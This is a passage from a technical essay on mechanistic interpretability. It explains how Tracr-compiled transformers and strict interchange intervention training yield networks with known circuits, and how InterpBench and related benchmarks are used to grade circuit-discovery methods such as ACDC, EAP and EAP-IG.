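Tracr builds the first step from an MLP and the second from an attention head, using a library of hand-designed parts. It gives every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. Of the 14 dimensions in this network's residual stream, 12 hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the fraction. Tracr's transformers always start with an attention layer and end with an MLP, so this one also has an attention layer and an MLP that do nothing.

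We can therefore read the whole computation off the residual stream, which is rarely possible in a trained network. As Gupta and colleagues point out, most of a Tracr network's weights and activations are zero, and its variables never share dimensions. Trained networks are thought to store many features in overlapping directions, which is called superposition. A method that relied on the zeros or the separate dimensions could find every circuit in Tracr's networks but fail on trained ones.

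Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks "a minimum bar". In *TracrBench*, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) assembled 121 RASP programs and their compiled transformers, which they recommend for testing interpretability methods but not for developing them. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) points out that Tracr assumes the network has no normalisation step and encodes each token's absolute position, assumptions that many current language models violate.

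Lindner and colleagues tried to make their networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The fraction network worked just as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A network that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the original outputs, where 1 would mean that they pointed in the same direction. The original network had a separate dimension for each position a number could move to, while the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number. The program therefore no longer described the network's mechanism exactly, although the network had been compiled so that it would.

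Gupta and colleagues instead use the compiled transformer as the target causal model and train a new transformer to match it. The causal model's variables are the compiled network's attention heads and MLPs. For example, if the base input is "x a c x" and the source input is "a x x x", copying the output of the MLP that marks each "x" from source to base changes the marks to 0, 1, 1, 1, so the compiled network outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. The new network is trained to output the same fractions when the corresponding swap is made in it. Gradient descent sets the new network's weights, so they need not be sparse or tidy.

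### What plain IIT leaves unchecked

Plain IIT cannot guarantee that the new network's circuit is the intended one, because it never copies the activations of components outside the alignment. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the function 3x + 2. The target causal model has a single variable, which holds the answer. The network has three components:

$$A=3x+2,\qquad B=x,\qquad C=-x,\qquad \text{output}=A+B+C$$

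Only A is aligned with the variable. B and C cancel on every ordinary input, so the output is always right. Now take 1 as the base and 4 as the source:

| Copied from the source | A | B | C | Output | Correct output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| A | 14 | 1 | −1 | 14 | 14 |
| B | 5 | 4 | −1 | 8 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −4 | 2 | 5 |

The network passes every test that IIT applies, with 100% accuracy and 100% IIA. But the last two rows show that B and C affect the output, although they have no role in the target causal model. If a benchmark included this network, a method that correctly included B and C in the circuit would be marked wrong.

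### The strictness loss

Strict IIT (SIIT) adds a loss for the swaps that plain IIT leaves out:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}}(\theta)=\sum_{b,\,s\,\in X}\mathrm{Loss}\Big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N}^{\theta},b,s,U)\Big)$$

Here U is a randomly chosen component outside the alignment, and y_b is the correct output for the base. Since U should play no part in the task, copying its activations from any source should not change the answer.

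To see how this removes B and C, give them adjustable weights, so that the output is A + wB + vC. The original network has w = v = 1. The table gives the difference between the output and the label for a base b and a source s:

| Loss | Copied from the source | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Nothing | (w − v)b |
| IIT | A | (w − v)b |
| Strictness | B | ws − vb |
| Strictness | C | wb − vs |

The task loss and the IIT loss are both zero whenever w = v, so neither penalizes the network for using B and C as long as their contributions cancel. The strictness errors are zero for all pairs of inputs only if w and v are both zero.

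The full objective has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{task}}(\theta)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IIT}}(\theta)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{strict}}(\theta)$$

Gupta and colleagues set λ between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task. In a trial on four tasks, 0.5 usually worked best. Lower values reduced strict interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps outside the alignment that leave the output unchanged, and higher values reduced IIA.

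The strictness loss allows an unused component to add a constant to the output. Suppose A holds 3x − 5 and B holds 7 on every input, while C is zero. The output is still 3x + 2, and copying A still gives the right counterfactual answer. Copying B replaces 7 with 7, so all three losses are zero, even though the network would give wrong answers without B. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that a component may also be constant on the task's inputs but vary on others.

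### The networks in InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues used SIIT to build InterpBench, a collection of 86 networks. They report that 85 are based on Tracr programs and one on a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit for names. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs from a few examples, and the other 59 came from TracrBench. The tasks include checking whether numbers are prime, removing repeated tokens and detecting spam from keywords.

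*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) counts the collection slightly differently, listing 84 cases from RASP programs and two versions of the name task. The program that removes consecutive duplicates appears in both of Gupta and colleagues' task lists, which probably explains why the later paper lists one fewer program.

The alignment matches each MLP in the compiled network to the MLP in the same layer of the new network, and each attention head to a randomly chosen head in the same layer. Tracr's networks usually have only one or two heads per layer, so Gupta and colleagues gave the new networks up to four, which left some heads with no role in the circuit. Without these spare heads, a circuit-discovery method would have few components it could wrongly include in the circuit.

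Gupta and colleagues trained the first 16 Tracr-based networks on 20,000 to 120,000 random inputs each. They continued until IIA and strict accuracy both reached 100% on separate validation inputs, which usually took one to eight hours on a single GPU. Most of the 69 networks they added later fall just short of 100% on at least one of the two measures. For example, the network that counts how often each token occurs has an IIA of 99.92% and a strict accuracy of 99.62%.

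The network for the name task has six layers with four heads each. In its target causal model, a "duplicate token" step finds the name that occurs twice, an "inhibition" step passes this information on, and a "name mover" step raises the scores of all the other names. Each step corresponds to an entire layer instead of a single head, so this network's alignment is coarser than those of the Tracr-based networks. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained a similar network for their own interpretability benchmark, because knowing the true connections let them score methods directly against those connections.

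Most of the circuits are tiny. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, counted 163 components in the 84 RASP-based circuits, an average of 1.94 per circuit, with a range of one to ten. Many of the programs, such as those that cube each number or take its square root, do the same thing to every token separately, which a single MLP can do.

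The IIT test is less informative for small circuits. If a circuit has only one component, copying that component from the source should produce the source's ordinary answer. The same is true of the fraction example, because the marks determine everything that follows. Such a swap confirms that the information passes through the right component, but unlike the swaps in the digit and navigation tasks, it does not test whether the network can combine one variable from the source with another from the base.

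The networks in InterpBench are also less varied than their number suggests. When Tan and colleagues adapted the benchmark for their own experiments, they dropped 48 of the 84 RASP-based cases because these had the same circuits as eight cases they kept. They excluded another case because the released network was defective.

Adding more networks can also be difficult. Tan and colleagues tried to train networks on 30 further TracrBench programs with SIIT. One program did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks failed to reproduce their program's behaviour on new inputs, leaving eight usable networks. SIIT therefore does not reliably produce a network with a known circuit, and researchers have to check each network before using it.

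### Does the rest of the network stay out of the way?

Gupta and colleagues tested SIIT by copying each component in turn and counting how often the output changed. They call this share the component's effect:

$$\mathrm{effect}(V)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,\,s)\,\in D}\mathbf{1}\Big[\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N},b,s,V)\neq y_b\Big]$$

D is a set of test pairs. Components in the circuit should have a clear effect, and all the others should have none. When the output is a number instead of a category, a difference of less than 0.05 does not count as a change.

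Gupta and colleagues compared three kinds of network on the same tasks: the compiled Tracr networks, networks trained with SIIT, and networks trained the same way but without the strictness loss (IIT). Components outside the circuit had little or no effect in the compiled networks, but many of them often changed the output in the IIT networks, so the problem in the 3x + 2 example also occurs in practice. Adding the strictness loss largely removed this problem. In 12 of the 16 main SIIT networks, no component outside the circuit had an effect that rounds to 1% or more. The largest effect was 9%, in the network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, even though the strictness loss had its highest weight there.

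Most components inside the circuits had effects close to 100%. But in the network that copies its input unchanged, one component of the official circuit had no effect that the test could detect. A method that left out this component would still be penalised.

The comparison is good evidence that the strictness loss works for the swaps it trains on. Gupta and colleagues also tested the networks by removing components instead of copying in their activations from another input. They replaced a component's activations with their average over the data (mean ablation) or with zeros (zero ablation).

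Replacing one component at a time with its average gave almost the same results as copying, but setting it to zero (zero ablation) did not. In 8 of the 16 networks, zeroing some component outside the circuit changed at least 1% of the answers. The effect was largest in a network that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets so far from the fraction of opening ones. Half of the components outside its circuit each changed at least 75% of the answers when set to zero, and one changed all of them.

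A constant contribution would produce this pattern. In the example where B always holds 7, the average of B is also 7, so mean ablation changes nothing, while zero ablation lowers every output by 7. Many of the components with large effects under zero ablation varied little between inputs, which supports this explanation. But Gupta and colleagues could not account for all of them. They write that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but also that researchers widely regard zero ablation as unreliable, because it can put a network into a state that no input would produce.

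Replacing all the unused components with their averages at once gave a more worrying result. If only the circuit matters, the network should still give the right answers. Accuracy stayed at 100% for two of the 14 classification networks, but it fell below 90% for seven and to 63% for the worst. Only 52.5% of the bracket network's answers were accurate to within 0.05.

The network that computes the fraction of "x" tokens got no answers right by this standard. Its accuracy rose to 84.1% when Gupta and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.25, and to 98.9% when they allowed errors of up to 0.5. These margins are generous, since the fraction can only lie between 0 and 1.

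Constants alone cannot explain these failures, because replacing a constant with its average leaves it unchanged. Gupta and colleagues attribute the failures to the unusual state created by replacing many components at once. That may be right, but the strictness loss for these networks involved copying only one unused component at a time, so training never required the networks to ignore changes in several at once.

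The known circuits are also less precise than a full wiring diagram. Every swap in training replaces a component's whole output for every later component that receives it. No swap tests in isolation an individual connection, or the separate parts of an attention head that determine which positions it attends to and what information it copies. The benchmark still lists the connections in each circuit, taken from the compiled program.

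### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues compared their networks with transformers trained in the ordinary way on the same tasks. In one comparison, on the fraction task, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, to measure how far each network's distribution of weights was from the ordinary network's.

Another comparison measured behaviour by running a circuit-discovery method at a range of thresholds, replacing the components it rejected with their averages, and recording the network's accuracy each time. The accuracies of two networks are highly correlated if they drop at similar thresholds.

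| Training | Divergence from ordinary weights | Correlation with ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| Compiled by Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| IIT | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| SIIT | 0.16 | 0.80 |

On both measures, SIIT networks are much closer to ordinary networks than Tracr's are. Plain IIT scores slightly better than SIIT, perhaps because it lets the network use all its components, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small to support a conclusion.

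The evidence for realism is still limited, because the divergence comes from a single task and the correlations from five. The distribution of weights also doesn't show how they are arranged, so shuffling all the weights in a layer would destroy the computation but leave the distribution unchanged. Gupta and colleagues made these comparisons on networks they trained specially with the same dimensions as Tracr's, not on the larger networks in the benchmark.

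Gupta and colleagues found that the benchmark's networks had very small gradients, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every swap. This could put circuit-discovery methods that rely on gradients at a disadvantage they would not have on an ordinary network.

Each InterpBench network is a small transformer trained on one simple task, whereas a language model does thousands of things with the same components. Some researchers have therefore tried to put known algorithms into existing language models. In *Tracr-Injection*, Vergara-Browne and Soto (2025) trained a pre-trained model to carry out three RASP algorithms and could read the programs' variables from part of its residual stream. *A CPU Inside an LLM* describes a way to write exact circuits into a pre-trained model's weights without training. Both methods put the known computation in a model that has learned much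 else, which is more realistic than training a network from scratch for one task.

### Swapping several unused components at once

*Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (Anders and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) changed SIIT in two main ways. The first change was in how the three losses update the weights. Gupta and colleagues had taken a separate gradient step for each loss because a single step on the sum gave worse results. Anders and Garriga-Alonso found the separate steps troubling because each one lowers one loss without accounting for the other two.

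They traced the problem to the settings of Adam, the optimiser that adjusts the weights. Adam scales its steps using a running average of past squared gradients. With the usual setting of 0.999, this average reflects roughly the last thousand steps. Lowering the setting to 0.9 shortened this to about ten steps, and training on the sum then succeeded.

The other change addresses what they call backup behaviour, in which unused components stand in for one another. If the program copies only one unused component at a time, the others are always intact and can make up for the change. Anders and Garriga-Alonso imagine two spare heads that both repeat the work of the aligned head, followed by an MLP that ignores whichever head disagrees with the others. A simple majority vote of this kind would fail the IIT loss, because the spare heads would outvote the aligned head whenever its activations came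 from the source. Other arrangements can pass, however. Suppose that A holds 3x + 2, that the spare heads B and C each hold x, and that the last layer also has access to x itself:

$$\text{output}=A+(B-x)(C-x)$$

With 1 as the base and 4 as the source, copying A gives 14, as it should. Copying B alone gives 5 + 3 × 0 = 5, and copying C alone also gives 5. The network passes every IIT swap and every strictness swap of a single component. But copying B and C together gives 5 + 3 × 3 = 14, when it should still give 5. The AND network with second copies of its inputs had a similar flaw, which only a joint swap could expose.

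Anders and Garriga-Alonso therefore include each unused component in the swap with 50% probability, independently of the others. In this example, the program copies B and C together in a quarter of the draws, and the strictness loss then penalises the error. A long training run swaps many different combinations of unused components, so the network cannot rely on any particular one being intact.

Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 networks they later added to InterpBench. The idea fits the earlier result that accuracy fell when they replaced all unused components together, but there is no direct evidence that it solves the problem. Anders and Garriga-Alonso present backup behaviour as speculation, and the ablation results cover only the 16 networks built before the changes.

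Anders and Garriga-Alonso also reviewed the InterpBench networks that were public at the time. They concluded that some of the tasks did not work as intended and others required only memorisation. They considered five tasks the most robust, including the fraction task and the removal of consecutive duplicates. A network that has memorised a table of answers can still have a known circuit, but finding the component that holds the table is much easier than tracing an algorithm with several steps.

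### Several circuits in one network

The main aim of their project was to build networks in which several known circuits share components. In ordinary networks, a single neuron often responds to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. These polysemantic neurons make it hard to explain a network one neuron at a time. They are of little use in a network with only one small task.

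Anders and Garriga-Alonso designed algorithms for four tasks by hand:

- Decide whether a string of brackets is balanced.
- Decide whether it has more opening than closing brackets.
- Remove consecutive duplicates from a string of letters.
- Remove every letter that has occurred before.

Anders and Garriga-Alonso first trained a separate transformer on each task to make sure that heads and MLPs could carry out the algorithm. In the bracket task, almost all random strings are unbalanced, so a network could be right about 99% of the time by always answering "unbalanced". Swaps between two unbalanced strings would also rarely change the label. They therefore added many balanced strings, and strings that break only one of the two rules for balance: no bracket may close before it opens, and the totals must match at the end.

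They then combined several algorithms into one target causal model. Every input starts with a token that identifies the task, and one attention head is assigned to read it. The circuits use separate attention heads but share the same MLP. For every input, the target causal model runs all the algorithms and collects the variables that belong to the shared MLP. Swapping that MLP copies all of these variables at once.

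Swaps between tasks can require the target causal model to apply a bracket algorithm to letters. This happens when the head that reads the task token takes its value from a bracket example while the base is a string of letters. Each task numbers its tokens separately, so the algorithm treats "a" and "b" as the two brackets, but the number for "c" does not correspond to any bracket. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replace each "c" with a random bracket. The label may then depend on a random choice that is not available to the network being trained, which makes the training signal from these swaps noisy.

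Anders and Garriga-Alonso hoped that sharing an MLP between tasks would lead to polysemantic neurons, but they did not have time to test whether it did. The training does not require such neurons, because each swap replaces the whole MLP, so the MLP could use a different group of neurons for each task and still pass every swap. Anders and Garriga-Alonso could have forced the tasks to share neurons by aligning their variables with the same small part of the MLP, but they wanted any sharing to arise from gradient descent, as it does in ordinary networks. A first check would be to record which neurons respond to the variables of more than one task.

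They also planned to use the networks to test sparse autoencoders, a popular tool that breaks activations down into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Anders and Garriga-Alonso point out that if the autoencoder does not find the variables of the known algorithm, either the autoencoder has failed or SIIT has not produced the intended representation. Passing every swap does not rule out the second possibility, because neurons aligned with a + b, for example, can pass while holding a and b separately. SIIT can show which components a task depends on, but a fair test of an autoencoder also requires independent evidence of how those components represent their variables.

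## Testing circuit-discovery methods on networks with known circuits

Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench mainly to grade circuit-discovery methods by comparing the circuit a method finds with the one the training was meant to impose.

### Scoring a ranking of connections

We can draw a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs and whose edges carry one component's output to another. Most methods score each edge, and the researcher keeps the edges above some threshold. Gupta and colleagues avoid choosing a threshold by using the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which measures how well a method ranks edges in the known circuit above edges outside it.

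Suppose a network has head A in its first layer and head B in its second. If we ignore the direct connection from input to output, there are five edges. The circuit runs from the input through A to the output, and B is a spare. A method gives these scores:

| Edge | In the circuit? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| input → A | yes | 0.9 |
| A → B | no | 0.6 |
| A → output | yes | 0.5 |
| input → B | no | 0.2 |
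| B → output | no | 0.1 |

Now lower the threshold so that it admits one edge at a time:

| Edges admitted | Share of circuit edges admitted | Share of other edges admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the middle column against the last one. The area under it is 1/2 × 1/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 5/6, or about 0.83. The same number is the share of pairs, each with one circuit edge and one other edge, that the method ranks in the right order:

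$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{|I|\,|O|}\sum_{e\in I}\ \sum_{e'\in O}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathrm{score}(e)>\mathrm{score}(e')\big]$$

I is the set of edges in the circuit, and O is the set of edges outside it. A tie counts as half. Only one of the six pairs here, A → output and A → B, is in the wrong order. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

A method with a high AUROC can still rank many wrong edges near the top. If 10 of 1,000 edges belong to the circuit, an AUROC of 0.95 means that, on average, about 50 wrong edges rank above each circuit edge.

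### The five methods tested in 2024

ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) starts at the network's output and works backwards. At each edge, it replaces the signal with the one that edge carries on another input and measures how much the output changes. If the change is below a threshold, ACDC removes the edge.

Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to train a mask to switch off as much of the network as possible while preserving the network's output. Gupta and colleagues tested one version that masks nodes and another that masks edges.

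Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of replacing each signal without actually replacing it. It uses gradients to score all the edges at once, so it is much faster than testing them one by one. For an edge from component u to component v, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{effect}(u\to v)\approx(a_u-a'_u)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

Here a_u and a′_u are u's outputs on the original input and on the other input, a_v is the input to v, and m measures the network's performance on the task.

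The estimate is accurate only if m changes linearly between the two inputs. Suppose m = min(a, 1), which levels off once a reaches 1, and a is 3 on the original input and 0 on the other. The true effect is 1, but the gradient at a = 3 is zero, so EAP estimates no effect. The integrated-gradients version (EAP-IG) averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs. At 0.3, 0.9, 1.5, 2.1 and 2.7, the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. They average 0.4, so the estimate is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2.

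Gupta and colleagues had to convert the methods' results in two ways before comparing them. All five methods treat the parts of an attention head as separate nodes, but SIIT constrains only whole heads, so they counted a head as found if a method found any of its parts. For node probing, they counted an edge as found if the method kept the components at both ends. This puts node probing at a disadvantage, because it can't keep two components while rejecting the connection between them.

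### Results on sixteen networks

Gupta and colleagues ran the five methods on the 16 main InterpBench networks. The table compares ACDC's AUROC with that of each other method:

| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Node probing | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Edge probing | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.555 |

The effect size is the probability that ACDC scores higher on a randomly chosen network than the other method does on a randomly chosen network. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and Gupta and colleagues count values above 0.56 as small effects and above 0.71 as large ones. ACDC was clearly better than node probing and plain EAP, and EAP did worse than all the other methods.

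Gupta and colleagues conclude that ACDC is significantly better than edge probing but indistinguishable from EAP-IG. There is little evidence for treating edge probing and EAP-IG differently. Both effects are below the usual threshold for a small effect, and the effect for EAP-IG is slightly larger than the one for edge probing. A single p-value of 0.028 is also weak evidence when there are ten pairs of methods to compare. It is safer to regard ACDC, EAP-IG and edge probing as tied.

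The p-values don't seem to come from the Mann–Whitney test, which the paper names. That test ignores which scores belong to the same network. With 16 scores per method, it would give a p-value of about 0.7 for an effect of 0.541, and about 0.02 for node probing. The published values fit a test that compares the methods network by network, which makes sense when every method runs on the same networks.

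ACDC did worse than every other method except EAP on the network that checks whether each token's length is odd or even, and Gupta and colleagues have not explained why. ACDC also found circuits more easily in Tracr's compiled networks than in the SIIT versions. On all but five tasks, its edge AUROC was at least as high on the compiled network. A benchmark made only of compiled networks would therefore have made ACDC look better.

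### Why the earlier comparison found no difference

ACDC's developers had compared it with subnetwork probing in 2023, mostly on circuits that people had found by hand, and the two methods scored about the same. Errors in those circuits could hide a real difference. If the people who mapped the five-edge network had wrongly included A → B in the circuit, the ranking above would score 1 instead of 5/6, because the three supposed circuit edges are at the top. A better method might rank the two true circuit edges first, followed by input → B, A → B and B → output. The same error would lower its score from 1 to 5/6, so the worse method would score higher.

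However, wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation. The 2023 comparison also included a few compiled networks with known circuits, and it found no clear difference between the methods on those either. InterpBench has more tasks, which makes a difference easier to detect, and small networks that run simple algorithms may happen to suit ACDC.

### Small gradients and the worst-case argument

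The very small gradients in the InterpBench networks may explain EAP's poor results. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor would not change the ranking or the AUROC. But if the output has levelled off with respect to some components and not others, as in the min(a, 1) example, EAP will rank some important edges too low. EAP-IG, which is designed for this case, did well.

SIIT aligned whole heads and MLPs, so the benchmark also can't be used to test whether a method would find the right neurons within an MLP or the right part of a head.

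Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that results on such small, single-task networks may not carry over to larger models, but argue that InterpBench still serves as a "worst-case analysis", because a method that can't find the circuit in a simple network won't give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. This holds only if the simple networks are easier in every way that matters to the method. Their small gradients may make them harder for EAP, so its failure on them doesn't imply that it will fail on ordinary networks.

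### Known and ordinary networks side by side

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) of Mueller and colleagues allows a rough check of the worst-case argument. It tests circuit-discovery methods on four ordinary language models and on one network that the researchers trained with SIIT to complete sentences with the right name. For the SIIT network they report AUROC. The ordinary models have no known circuits, so there they measure faithfulness, the share of the network's performance that a circuit retains when everything outside it takes its activations from another input:

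$$f(C)=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(N)-m(\varnothing)}$$

C is the circuit, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with every component replaced. m is the difference between the network's scores for the right answer and for the answer to the other input. If f is 1, the circuit does exactly as well as the whole network. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits with 0.1% to 100% of the edges and report the average distance between f and 1.

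The table shows some of their results on the name task. "Exact edge patching" replaces each signal in turn and measures the effect that EAP estimates.

| Method | SIIT network, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, distance (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
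| EAP with average activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

EAP nearly matches the best method on GPT-2 and ties for first on Llama-3.1, so its failure on InterpBench in 2024 did not predict failure on ordinary models. Even on the SIIT network, it does slightly better than one version of EAP-IG.

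Exact edge patching ranks the edges of the SIIT network worse than chance, yet it comes first on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that it did badly because it is slow, so they could run it on fewer examples. They also point out that it tests each edge separately, which may not predict the effect of removing several together.

The columns may disagree because methods perform differently on SIIT networks and ordinary ones, or because faithfulness is a poor guide to whether a circuit is correct. MIB can't separate these explanations, because it uses different measures for the two kinds of network. It also has only one SIIT network, on which the random ranking's score differed from the expected 0.5 by 0.06, so differences of a few hundredths mean little.

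Researchers have since competed to improve on MIB's results. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions helped. The organisers scored circuits by faithfulness, so the significance of these gains depends on how reliable that measure is.

### Using known circuits to test faithfulness

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested the faithfulness metric on ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary language models. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size. First they measured which circuit was more faithful on 100 inputs, meaning the one whose output probabilities were closer to the whole network's. Then they measured which circuit gave the right answer more often on 100 new inputs. For nearly every task, the right answer was the whole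 network's own output. If the two measures ranked the circuits differently, faithfulness had misranked the pair.

They ran ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edge probing many times and compared the circuits each method found. Faithfulness misranked 8.7% of pairs in the InterpBench networks and 18.0% in the ordinary models. When they replaced the signals outside the circuit with zeros instead of activations from other inputs, the rates rose to 28.9% and 41.2%. The tasks differ between the two groups, but the results suggest that testing only on InterpBench would make faithfulness look more reliable than it is.

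Many of the mistakes were small, though. Without zeros, when the worse of two circuits in an InterpBench network scored higher on faithfulness, it was worse by less than half a percentage point on average, whichever method had found the pair. With 100 test inputs per task, differences that small could easily be chance.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replaced signals, which put the circuit in conditions that never occur in the intact network. They selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored some of the original signals outside the circuits. In 96 cases, at least one restoration led to the better circuit ranking higher on faithfulness, including on new inputs. Because they tried up to 50 restorations per pair, this shows that the replaced signals can cause a misranking, but not how much of the overall misranking rate they explain.

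### Is the known circuit the right answer?

The same experiments raise a problem for InterpBench. When Geng and colleagues ran only the known circuits, the answers matched those of the whole networks 97.3% to 100% of the time. Circuits of the same size found by EAP-IG matched more often on nine of the ten tasks and equally often on the other. Either the known circuits leave out something that the networks use, or the EAP-IG circuits reproduce the answers without being the real mechanism. Scoring methods by AUROC presupposes the second explanation, because it counts every departure from the known circuit as an error.

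Geng and colleagues found that keeping only the edges listed in the benchmark could omit contributions that the circuit's components make to the output, so they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. But *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that components can then use connections that nobody has identified as part of the circuit.

The edges are uncertain because no swap in SIIT tests a single connection on its own. InterpBench therefore tests whether a method finds the right components more reliably than whether it finds the right edges, even though researchers mostly report scores for edges.

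Ordinary networks provide no better standard. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to find a unique or provably correct circuit in a real-world transformer. For this reason, the software toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) separately reports several measures that may disagree, including how well a circuit reproduces the network's behaviour, how much its components overlap with those of another circuit, and how useful it is in applications.

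### Newer methods

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses InterpBench to test CircuitLasso, a method that doesn't swap activations. CircuitLasso records the network's activations on many inputs and uses linear regression to predict each component's activations from those of earlier components. A penalty sets most of the regression weights to zero, and the remaining weights indicate the circuit's edges.

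Yin and colleagues counted how many edges one would have to add or remove to turn each method's circuit into the known one. If a method kept the top two edges in the five-edge example, it would have two errors, because it would include A → B and miss A → output. The averages over the 16 main networks and the one for names were:

| Method | Wrong or missing edges | Seconds per network |
|---|---|---|
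| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-IG and three times as fast. Most of the three methods' errors were missed edges. Three errors are a lot for circuits this small, since a chain of two components has only three edges from input to output.

CircuitLasso's success is surprising because it uses no interventions, and activations can contain information that the network never uses. A network trained on one small task probably has less of this unused information than a language model, so this result is weak evidence that CircuitLasso would find the right circuits in larger networks.

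Tan and colleagues used the known circuits for training as well as testing. They trained a graph neural network, which passes information between connected parts of a graph, to predict which edges belong to a circuit. They did this because the effect of changing one edge can depend on whether another is also changed. For example, in the network with two spare heads whose contributions multiply, changing either head alone has no effect, but changing both does.

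They developed the method on 25 networks and tested it on 16 others, where its median AUROC was 0.946. Without information passing between edges, the median was still 0.926, so most of the performance came from each edge's own features. Another method they adapted, which has to start afresh on each network, reached 0.950. All the networks come from the same kind of programs and the same training procedure, so the graph network may have learned regularities of the benchmark that ordinary networks don't share.

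Known circuits can also be used to test how well a method explains what each component does, which is the next step after finding a circuit. Khan and colleagues gave language-model agents the circuits of 84 InterpBench networks and asked them to run experiments and describe the components. They left out the name task because the agents might remember the published circuit. The best agent chose the correct role for 79% of components from five options, such as combining two values or moving information between positions. Always choosing the most common role would have scored 44%. The agents usually started with sensible hypotheses and made more of their mistakes when testing them. In an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion weights, one agent correctly explained 8 of the 10 components of a circuit for adding three numbers.

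### Sparse autoencoders and learned subspaces

Nobody seems to have used the InterpBench networks to test sparse autoencoders. Gupta and colleagues chose not to, because the networks have too few features for the results to mean much. They suggest using SIIT to align variables with smaller parts of the network, such as subspaces, so that researchers could test both sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS).

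MIB compares these methods on ordinary language models, using IIA for most tasks. In one task, the proposed causal model first finds the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question and then looks up its letter. For the position variable in Gemma-2, DAS had an average IIA of 77%, compared with 63% for selected single neurons and 51% for selected sparse-autoencoder features. Across all tasks, DAS did best and the autoencoder features were no better than neurons. DAS has an advantage because it learns its directions from the same kind of swaps that determine the score.

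A low score is hard to interpret when the network's mechanism is unknown. Mueller and colleagues also looked for the variable that records whether to carry a one when adding two-digit numbers. In Llama-3.1, DAS seemed to find it when they used only swaps that change the carry, but failed when they chose the inputs at random. DAS had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead, which changes along with the carry in the first kind of swap. The model may have no carry variable, or it may store one in a form that DAS can't represent. Researchers could test the second possibility by training a network with IIT to use a carry variable and checking whether DAS finds it.

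## What the training costs, and what success or failure shows

Most networks trained with an intervention loss did their tasks about as well as before, or better. This matters because imposing a carry variable on a network would be of little use if the network then got more sums wrong. In the table, figures are percentages unless the row gives a unit, and "held" means a change of no more than one point.

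| Task and test | Without the loss | With it | Performance | Extra information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, training images | 99.10 | 99.60 | held | Answers for recombined digits |
| Digits, withheld combinations | 0.00 | 93.93 | rose | The same, including withheld combinations |
| Navigation, novel size | 41.67 | 65.65 | rose | Answers for recombined targets and distances |
| Navigation, novel direction | 0.00 | 0.26 | held | The same |
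| Entailment | about 90 | close to 100 | rose | Relation between verb phrases |
| Reversal, unseen tokens | 0.25 | 28.01 | rose | Spelling of each token, in training and at test time |
| Hardest word search | 64.13 | 64.82 | held | Spelling of the training tokens |
| Six-layer BERT student, SQuAD | 70.23 | 71.96 | rose | Teacher's outputs after swaps |
| Star ratings, BERT, human edits (macro-F1) | 70 | 69 | held | Classifier's outputs for edited reviews, concept labels |
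| Star ratings, LSTM, sampled reviews (macro-F1) | 60 | 56 | fell | Classifier's outputs for similar reviews, concept labels |
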